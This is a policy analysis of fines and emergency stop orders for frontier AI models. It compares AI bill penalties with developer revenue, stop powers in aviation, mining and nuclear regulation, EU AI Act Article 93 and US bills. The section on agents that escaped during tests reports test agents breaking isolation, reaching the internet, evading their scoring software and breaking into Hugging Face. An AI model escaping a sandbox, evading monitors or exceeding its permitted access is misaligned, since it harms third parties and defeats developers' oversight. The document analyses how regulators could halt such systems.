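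Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts. Illinois has the same rule. In either state, a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties and could keep operating unless the state used some other power.

Legislators considered larger sums. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. Its successor, SB 53, started with a maximum of $10 million, which was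 cut to $1 million, according to an official analysis for the California Legislature.

New York also cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The same amendment limited them to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is also California's threshold. In either state, the fine for a first violation therefore cannot exceed 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for the reduction. Fines this small would not worry such a developer, though a lawsuit by an attorney general might if the developer cares about its reputation.

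### Who could afford to defy an order

Members of the US Congress have proposed much larger daily amounts. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The table below compares these and two smaller amounts with the revenue of two frontier developers. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025.

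| Penalty per day | Penalty per year | Share of Anthropic's run-rate revenue | Share of Alphabet's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $7.3 billion | 9% | 1.8% |
| $10 million | $3.65 billion | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| $1 million | $365 million | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| $250,000 | about $91 million | 0.11% | 0.02% |

Alphabet could pay any of these out of profit, which was about $130 billion in 2025. Anthropic could easily pay the two smaller amounts, but the larger ones would hurt. It took in $16.8 billion from July to September and was profitable on an adjusted basis, which usually leaves out some costs, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. A headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) puts its operating loss for the quarter at $567 million. A penalty of $20 million a day would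 have added $1.84 billion to that loss. Anthropic could probably have covered the added loss with investors' money for a while, but investors may become less generous, since the company's own filing warns that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

A company deciding whether to obey would look mainly at the profit from the disputed model. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from that model, the model would bring in about $111 million a day at the October rate. A $20 million daily penalty would make defiance unprofitable only if the company kept less than 18 cents of each dollar of that revenue after the cost of running the model.

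Facebook's experience suggests that a large technology company can absorb a fine on this scale. In 2019 the FTC fined it $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. That was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, the same share as for Anthropic in the top row of the table. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion, and its share price rose when newspapers reported the settlement.

The same $20 million a day would ruin a smaller developer. Lieu's bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their AI, and the penalty would reach that amount in 25 days. A penalty based on a percentage of turnover spreads the burden more evenly. At the DSA's 5 percent of daily turnover, Alphabet would owe about $55 million a day, and Anthropic about $11 million at its October revenue rate.

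Article 101 also uses a percentage, but the fine is a single sum capped at 3 percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' worth. Because the cap is based on the preceding financial year, it also favours fast-growing companies. The growth rate that 24/7 Wall St. reports implies that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. If sales ran at that pace throughout 2025, the ceiling on a fine decided in 2026 would be roughly $160 million, less than the company's daily revenue from July to September 2026. A fine decided in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover, and its ceiling would probably exceed $1 billion. Both ceilings assume that the preceding year means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law. Christoph calculates that Alphabet could face more than €9 billion, but he counts the whole group's turnover. Article 101 refers to the turnover of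 the "provider", so a developer within a larger group might argue that only its own revenue counts.

### Keeping a fine from becoming a price

A low fine can lead people to treat a breach as something they can buy. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a ten-shekel fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may respond differently from parents, and the fine was much smaller than a corporate penalty, but a developer could also treat a $1 million penalty as the price of a breach.

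US banking law raises the maximum daily penalty with the seriousness of the breach. An ordinary violation carries up to $5,000 a day, rising to $25,000 if, for example, it is part of a pattern or brings the bank a profit. A bank that knowingly breaks the law and causes a substantial loss, or makes a substantial gain, can owe up to $1 million a day or 1 percent of its assets, whichever is lower. Regulators adjust all these figures for inflation. Continuing after a warning can therefore multiply a bank's maximum penalty by two hundred. The largest banks, though, can easily pay even the top penalty, because for them it is a fixed amount.

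Other regulators take away the profit from a breach. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority starts with any profit the firm made, then adds a penalty that often depends on the revenue of the business concerned. It can raise the total if that seems too small to deter. Both parts are necessary, because a company that only had to return its gains when caught would still profit on average.

In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed using photos of users it had misled. Having to delete a frontier model would cost a developer far more than any fine in current AI law, and a wealthy developer could not absorb the loss as easily as a fine. However, the regulator would have to check that no copies remained.

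Lawmakers can also multiply the penalty for deliberate breaches. US workplace safety law sets the maximum for a wilful or repeated violation at ten times the maximum for an ordinary serious one. New York and Illinois only triple the maximum, and only for later violations. A developer that deliberately ignores its safety framework for the first time therefore faces the same $1 million maximum as one that accidentally overlooks part of it, although the court can consider severity when setting the fine.

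### What happens to large fines on appeal

One objection to bigger fines is that companies fight them, often successfully. A company facing a $2 billion fine can sensibly spend $50 million on lawyers even if it has only a 5 percent chance of overturning the fine, because that chance is worth $100 million. The same chance of overturning a $1 million fine is worth only $50,000, too little to justify a legal fight.

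Several large European fines have been reduced or annulled in court. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominance of the chip market. A court annulled the fine in 2022, the Commission imposed a new one of €376 million for the part of the case that survived, and the court cut that to €237 million in December 2025. In 2022 the court also annulled the Commission's entire €997 million fine against Qualcomm. Fines can also shrink before they reach a court. Britain's data protection regulator announced in 2019 that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach, but it imposed £20 million after hearing the company's arguments. The effects of the pandemic accounted for only £4 million of the reduction.

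Other large fines have mostly survived appeal. The EU's highest court upheld a €2.42 billion fine against Google in 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it, and a lower court cut another Google fine of €4.34 billion by only 5 percent. In the Intel and Qualcomm cases, the judges objected to the Commission's analysis or procedure more than to the size of the fine. Careful casework would therefore protect a fine better than lowering it would, but it needs experienced staff, and the AI Office has few. Article 101 makes an appeal slightly risky for the developer because it lets the Court of Justice increase a fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

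Even a fine that is upheld may not bring quick compliance. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the technical information needed to make their products work with Windows. When Microsoft did not supply adequate information, the Commission charged it €1.5 million a day, equal to about 5 percent of Microsoft's daily profit at the time. These penalties came to €280.5 million by June 2006. Microsoft did not fully comply until October 2007, three and a half years after the order. In 2008 the Commission added €899 million because Microsoft had asked unreasonable prices for the information, and a court later reduced that sum by only €39 million.

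## Emergency stop orders in aviation, mining, nuclear power and other industries

A fine lets the activity continue while the company decides what to do, so Microsoft kept selling Windows throughout its dispute with the European Commission. Where continuing could kill people, some but not all safety regulators can issue an emergency order, an administrative order that takes effect immediately, with any hearing or court review afterwards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes public powers to stop an activity as graded, from petitioning a court up to issuing a direct order.

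### From a court petition to an order on the spot

The weakest of these powers in American law covers most ordinary workplaces. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cannot close anything themselves. Under the statute reproduced in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury must warn the workers and the employer, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Only a federal judge can order people to leave. If the judge issues the order without notifying the employer, it lapses after five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker at risk can sue to force the Secretary to do so. When Congress passed the law in 1970, it considered and rejected letting officials close workplaces on their own authority.

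The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to go to court when air pollution endangers the public. But section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the agency issue its own order if a lawsuit could not protect people quickly enough. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order takes effect immediately and expires after sixty days unless the government sues. Until 1990 the limit was twenty-four hours. The agency has to show a danger but not that the polluter broke a rule, and EPA's *Guidance on Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999) calls the power "gap-filling".

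Mine inspectors work for the same Secretary of Labor as OSHA's inspectors, but they can issue a stop order without approval from a judge or a superior. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector who finds an imminent danger determines how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, apart from a few people such as those needed to remove the danger. The inspector signs the order, which lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The operator has thirty days to challenge it before the independent Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. The main question may be whether the inspector reasonably believed that the danger was imminent, as it was when a company called Knife River brought a dispute about a vehicle with defective brakes. However, neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief while the case continues, so the operator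 cannot reopen the area just by appealing.

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive have a similar power over most workplaces. They can serve a prohibition notice that immediately stops any activity they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury. The notice stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. In 2013 inspectors served one on Chevron over corroded stairways to the helicopter deck of a North Sea platform. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal could take such later evidence into account, so a notice can be cancelled even if the inspector acted reasonably on what was visible at the time.

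The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make its orders to a plant's owner take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if the owner broke the rules wilfully. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC acted because it no longer trusted the people running the plant, not because equipment had failed. The reactors stayed off for about two years while the owner replaced managers and retrained staff.

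The table compares these powers with that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Regulator | Trigger | Who issues the order | How long it lasts | Does a challenge suspend it? | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA (US workplaces) | Danger of death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Federal judge, at the Secretary of Labor's request | Five days without notice to the employer; otherwise the judge decides | Only if a court grants a stay | Contempt of court |
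| EPA (US air pollution) | Imminent and substantial endangerment, where a lawsuit would be too slow | EPA official | 60 days, plus at least 14 if the government sues | Only if a court grants a stay | Up to $48,762 a day per violation (2021 figure); up to five years in prison for a knowing violation |
| US mine inspectors | Imminent danger | The inspector | Until an inspector finds the danger gone | No, and no court may grant temporary relief | Up to $250,000, a year in prison, or both; more for a repeat offence |
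| NRC (US nuclear plants) | Public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | Senior NRC official | Until the NRC lifts it | No, but the owner can ask the NRC's hearing judges to set aside its immediate effect | $100,000 a day per violation before inflation adjustment; up to two years in prison if wilful |
| FAA (US aviation) | Emergency related to safety in air commerce | FAA Administrator | Until the FAA lifts it | Only if a court grants a stay | Fine for each flight; loss of a pilot's or airline's certificate |
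| Health and Safety Executive (Britain) | Risk of serious personal injury, in the inspector's opinion | The inspector | Until the firm removes the risk or the inspector withdraws the notice | Only if the tribunal agrees | Unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both |

The wording of the trigger for a stop order can matter as much as the order's speed. In the invented dispute over the power grid, the developer would argue that the danger is not imminent because nobody is currently attacking a grid. That argument might succeed under the American mining statute, but it would be much weaker under the British wording, which requires only a risk. The mining statute does have a slower procedure for some dangers that are not yet imminent. If existing technology cannot remove a hazard, and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to an imminent danger, the Secretary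 can close the area after an investigation and an opportunity for a public hearing.

### A refinery that disputed its order

In 2021 the EPA used its sixty-day power against Limetree Bay, the owner of an oil refinery on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery had restarted that February, and the EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) describes four serious incidents in less than four months. In the first, a flare sprayed oil mist over a neighbourhood where many people collect rainwater in cisterns for household use. Of the first 135 cistern samples with results, 70 showed contamination.

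On 14 May an EPA division director signed an order to stop refining. The company also had to pay for audits by outside auditors who had not worked for it in the previous three years. The auditors had to send their reports to the EPA and the company at the same time, without showing the company a draft first.

Limetree told the EPA the day before the order that it would voluntarily stop all processing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2021) later complaint. St. Croix Source's *Limetree Protests EPA Shutdown, Calls Order Unlawful* reported that its chief executive, Jeffrey Rinker, wrote that the idle refinery posed no immediate threat, so the EPA had no authority to issue an order and had to go to court. He also wanted auditors who already knew the plant. A developer that paused a model just before an order arrived could similarly argue that there was no immediate threat. But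 an order would still matter, because the developer would need the regulator's agreement to restart, whereas it could end a voluntary pause whenever it liked.

No court had to settle the point. On 12 July, with the sixty days almost over, the government sued, which automatically extended the order by fourteen days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay*, the company agreed the same day to remove any imminent danger and give ninety days' notice before restarting. It is hard to know how much of this the order achieved, because Limetree had no plans to restart by then and its refining business filed for bankruptcy that day.

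### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of Boeing's most widely used airliner. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the next day and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March, according to Perez. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify action, according to FAA statements (2021). He grounded it less than a day later. By then dozens of countries had acted, including Canada, and the FAA had not grounded a new type of aircraft since the Boeing 787 in 2013, according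 to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

Elwell relied on a statute that lets the Administrator issue immediately effective orders when an air safety emergency requires them. The evidence he summarised in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) was fairly thin. Wreckage had shown how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off, and analysts had refined the satellite data on its flight path. Together these pointed to "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash and a possible shared cause, which nobody had yet identified.

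The statute did not require proof of the cause, so the FAA could probably have grounded the aircraft two days earlier, when China did, but it was slower than other regulators to decide that the evidence was good enough. A regulator faced with a dangerous AI model might hesitate in the same way, even if its powers were well drafted.

The 737 MAX grounding shows less about whether the FAA could overcome a resistant manufacturer, because Boeing itself recommended suspending the entire global fleet of 371 aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*.

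### From halt to return

The grounding lasted twenty months and passed through a halt, an investigation, a fix, validation and a conditional return.

Because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, the halt let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers to move aircraft into storage or test repairs. Similarly, under OSHA's statute, a judge's order may not exclude from a factory the people needed to shut down a continuous process safely.

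The investigation came to focus on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Perez describes the problem as a flaw in the whole design, involving the software, the sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so changing a single part would not have been enough.

Boeing rewrote the software to fix the problem, and airlines had to retrain their pilots. In June 2019, while evaluating the modified software, the FAA found another potential risk and required Boeing to address it.

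Validation took much of 2020. FAA pilots and engineers tested the design changes in flight over three days that summer. In August the agency published the proposed changes and gave the public 45 days to comment. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then spent nine days evaluating the pilot training. An independent panel also reviewed the FAA's work, a sensible precaution because the agency had certified the original design.

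The FAA lifted the emergency order on 18 November 2020 (FAA, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, 2020), but no grounded airliner could carry passengers again that day. The agency had replaced the order with a permanent rule that required each existing American aircraft to receive the corrections "before further flight". Airlines also needed FAA approval for their new training programmes and had to do maintenance on aircraft that had stood idle. FAA staff planned to individually inspect every aircraft built during the grounding.

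The FAA never set a date for the aircraft's return and repeatedly described its approach as "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". It also did not wait for the accident investigators to finish. The aircraft stayed on the ground until Boeing could satisfy the FAA that it was safe, so every month of delay cost Boeing and the airlines money. The EPA's power is weaker in this respect, because the government must sue within sixty days to keep the plant closed.

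An open-ended halt can be unfair to a company that turns out to have been right. The aviation statute partly addresses this by requiring the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately. Courts can also intervene, as one did against the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling.

### Why firms rarely defy these orders

The maximum fines in these statutes are much smaller than the daily penalties in the American AI bills. In 2019 a small operator that flew a grounded 737 MAX faced a fine of up to $13,333 per flight, less than the fares from 150 passengers paying $100 each. The fine alone would not deter an airline that weighed penalties against revenue.

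A company that defied the FAA's order grounding a Boeing aircraft would have trouble finding people to fly it. A commercial flight needs pilots, dispatchers, ground crew and air traffic controllers, and any of them can refuse. The order applied to everyone who operated the aircraft, including the pilots. A pilot who disobeyed risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight and, more seriously, the loss of the certificate needed to work. The airline could lose its own certificate and, with it, the right to fly all its other aircraft. The FAA did not need Boeing's consent, because the order took effect through Boeing's customers.

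American mining law gives workers a financial reason to respect a stop order. Under the U.S. Code, miners sent home by an order receive their normal pay for the rest of the shift, and for up to four hours of the next shift if the order still stands. If the operator keeps them working despite the order, it owes every affected miner full pay on top of the wages they earn until it complies, which roughly doubles the wage bill for those miners. Each miner who claims the money also draws attention to the breach.

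Operating a mine while a stop order is in force is also an offence in itself. A prosecutor has to prove that the operator knowingly disobeyed the order, but does not have to wait for an accident or prove that one would have happened. Directors and managers who knowingly authorised the disobedience face the same fines and prison terms as the operator. A manager who has received a signed order from an inspector cannot use an unclear safety rule as an excuse.

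### What is different about a running model

Outsiders can usually see whether a firm is obeying an order to stop a physical operation, but they can't see which model a data centre is running. Airport staff and passengers would notice a grounded airliner taking off. On St. Croix, residents filmed the refinery's flare still burning a week after the EPA's order.

The difference is smallest for a model on public sale, since millions of customers would know within minutes if it were still answering. It is greatest for internal use, because a developer could take the model off the market and keep using it for the company's own research, with perhaps a few dozen engineers aware of it. Those engineers would not risk losing a government certificate, because their jobs don't require one.

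An order to delete a model is even harder to verify. In the Everalbum case, the FTC had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez notes that a company can copy weights quickly, and that further training may make a derived model hard to recognise.

Stopping the model may also fail to stop what it has set in motion. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions that other systems have already received. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where operators must shut things down in a set order. He also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an AI agent but did not, they mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. These proportions are only a rough guide, because two language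 models classified the incidents, which came from a public database of reported harms.

A company can distribute a software fix almost instantly, which is an advantage over aircraft. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending them an update, and no car had to leave the road. But somebody still has to decide whether the fix works. The FAA could test the 737 MAX against detailed certification standards it had developed over decades. No comparable standards exist for frontier models, so a regulator that halted one would also have to work out what evidence would justify letting it back into use.

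## Stop orders for AI models in EU law and US bills

Most AI laws contain no power like the one the FAA used to ground the 737 MAX. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. That proportion means little, because thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots. But only one of the binding provisions, Article 93 of the EU AI Act, applies to a general-purpose model itself rather than to a product or service built on it. The European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since August 2026.

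### Taking a model off the EU market

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a provider where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk;
- restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

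Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry them out, so they work much like orders.

Article 93 sets no separate test for taking a model off the market. In the hypothetical power grid dispute, the Commission would not have to show that anybody was about to attack a grid. But EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a court would probably ask why a milder measure, such as blocking certain kinds of questions, would not have been enough.

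The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information or a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides may prefer this, because the provider helps write its own terms and the Commission gets a written commitment without a long dispute about the evidence.

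A binding commitment may be harder to enforce than a requested measure. The Act's grounds for a fine include failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, but do not mention breaking a commitment. A provider could argue that the Commission had accepted its commitment but never requested the measure. Article 93 also has no clause like the one in EU competition law that lets the Commission reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments. The Commission would probably have to request the same measure formally, which would give the provider more time.

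The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, under a product-safety rule that the AI Act adopts, but it can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. Article 93 does not specify how long a restriction lasts or what evidence would end it. Perez found no instrument in force that settles who may authorise a halted AI system's return to service.

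### When the provider does not comply

If a provider ignores a request to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 but probably cannot add a daily penalty. The EU's treaties let national courts enforce a Commission fine against a company's property, but they don't provide the same route for a decision that requires a company to do something other than pay. Article 93 therefore gives the Commission no direct way to have the model switched off.

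Even a provider that complied would have to act only in the EU. It could withdraw the model from European customers but keep selling it elsewhere or using it internally.

The Act also regulates AI systems, the products that companies build on models. When one company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the product. Such an authority can require a company to withdraw a system that breaks the Act's rules, normally within fifteen working days. If the company does nothing, the authority must ban the system. But most of these rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that AI agents do not necessarily fall into this class. The EU has also postponed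 the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

High-risk systems will need a "stop" button or something similar. But the organisation using the system decides whether to press it, and Perez notes that no public authority has any power over the button. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also leaves the decision to companies. Those that sign it promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are not acceptable, but each company judges its own model's risks. A developer that disagreed with the AI Office about a model could keep selling it without breaking this promise.

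### Agents that escaped during tests

The incidents of summer 2026 raised a harder problem for Article 93, because they happened inside companies' own testing. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, running about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, they found a way to communicate, set up a message board, reached the open internet and tried to evade the software that was scoring them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. A later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal the test answers, as early accounts had described. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

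More disclosures followed in September. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in which one of its models reached outsiders' systems during a test, and OpenAI's models had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world testing once the agents are breaking into a real company. OpenAI could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that OpenAI never intended its agents to leave the laboratory.

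The Commission has two other arguments. First, the exemption covers only the period before release, so it would not protect a test of a model already on sale in the EU. Second, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. A company that sells such models in the EU might therefore have a duty to run its tests safely. The second argument is fairly strong for tests of a model already on the market, but weaker for tests of a model the company has never released.

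Even if the Commission won on these points, Article 93 would be of limited use against an unreleased model, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling only keep a model from customers. The Commission's power to request compliance with specific duties does not cover Article 55. It could request safer testing to reduce systemic risk, but only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. It might find it easier to fine a company for a past breach than to stop the next test.

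By early December the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings nor taken a position on the exemption in a formal decision.

### The American bills

No American law written for AI lets an official order the shutdown of a running model. California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office, but Perez notes that neither law gives the office authority to intervene or specifies what it should do with a report. The safety accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting a system.

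Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create such a power. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. Its sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and it had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

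Three US senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

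| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (H.R. 9925) | Senate duty-of-care draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident that has already occurred, outside structured testing | A "present or impending" risk of catastrophe | The government judges a model unsafe |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Not reported |
| Internal use | Unclear, because the bill covers companies that offer the technology to others | Covered, along with development | Not reported; the power concerns releases |
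| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable | Not reported |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days; a petition does not pause the order | Hearing at the Commerce Department; federal court once the order is final; a lawsuit does not pause the order | Challenge in federal court |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; ten years in prison if wilful | Not reported |

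### A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order before any harm occurs, if a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, or a model evading its developer's control. Because only the risk must be present or impending, not the harm, this test is probably easier to meet than the mining statute's test of imminent danger.

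In the power-grid dispute, the Secretary could probably meet the test if the government's testers had shown that an attack on that scale was plausible. The developer's complaint that its rivals sell equally capable models would probably not help it. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than another general-purpose model.

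The bill normally requires the Secretary to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but the Secretary can act without warning if the danger is too imminent to wait. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, effective that day. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, so the Secretary then has five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

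The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If the decision came after 15 April, the halt would end, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. A developer could therefore gain a good deal by making its hearing long and complicated, especially if the department had few people who understood the evidence.

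The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, would also run the hearing. Until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. After that, the burden would in practice shift to the developer, because judges could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer that the Secretary halted by mistake might lose 45 days of sales before an independent judge considered its case.

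To make an order harder to get around, the bill would extend it to versions of the model that the developer had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another, and to later models that the developer trained largely on the halted model's outputs. The order would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knew of it and helped the developer to break it. The Secretary could limit an order to particular uses or users, or allow the model to run with certain safeguards. Each order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Perez's criticism that proposals neglect the return to service does not take account of this bill, because he counts only one proposal in Congress for a power to stop AI systems, the AI Kill Switch Act.

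Section 8 is weaker on checking compliance because it gives the Secretary no power to inspect a data centre after issuing an order. The largest developers would have to employ a government-licensed reviewer with access to their records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the reviewer would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. A reviewer might notice that a model was still running after a stop order, but the developer would be paying the reviewer.

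The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and the Act would give the Secretary no authority over those models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the July incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would do more to ensure that companies were technically able to stop a model. They would have to maintain the ability to stop it from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut it down. After an order, a company would have to preserve the model weights and its records of the model's activity, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Department of Homeland Security would then have to verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection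 or other technical checks, so a developer that secretly kept using a halted model would run a real risk of being caught.

However, the Secretary could give an order only after a "covered incident". In the power-grid dispute, nobody has yet used the model to attack anything, so the testers' finding alone would not be enough.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was an actual incident, but it is doubtful that the bill would have covered it. Lieu's definition includes:

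- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

No death or damage on that scale was reported. Breaking into another company to study the scoring software looks like pursuing an unintended goal, and evading the scorer might count as concealment. But OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

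The government could answer that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of that environment. This answer is less convincing for "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. If all structured testing had to take place in a controlled environment, the definition of red-teaming would not need to include that condition. A court might still prefer the government's reading, since Congress is unlikely to want to exempt an attack on a real company. But the developer would have a serious argument, and a regulator needs a clearer power in an emergency.

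A developer could also argue that the bill does not cover an unreleased model. A company is covered if it makes "such technology" available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If these words refer to the particular model under test, a model that the company has never sold cannot qualify. This argument is weaker, because it would also exempt most new commercial models until the year after they had earned $500 million. A court would probably read the words as referring to the company's large AI systems in general, which would cover OpenAI. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, and could settle the question in an update. The Secretary could not change the definition of an incident, however, so the exclusion for testing would remain.

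The July incident cannot explain the bill's wording. The draft carries the date 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

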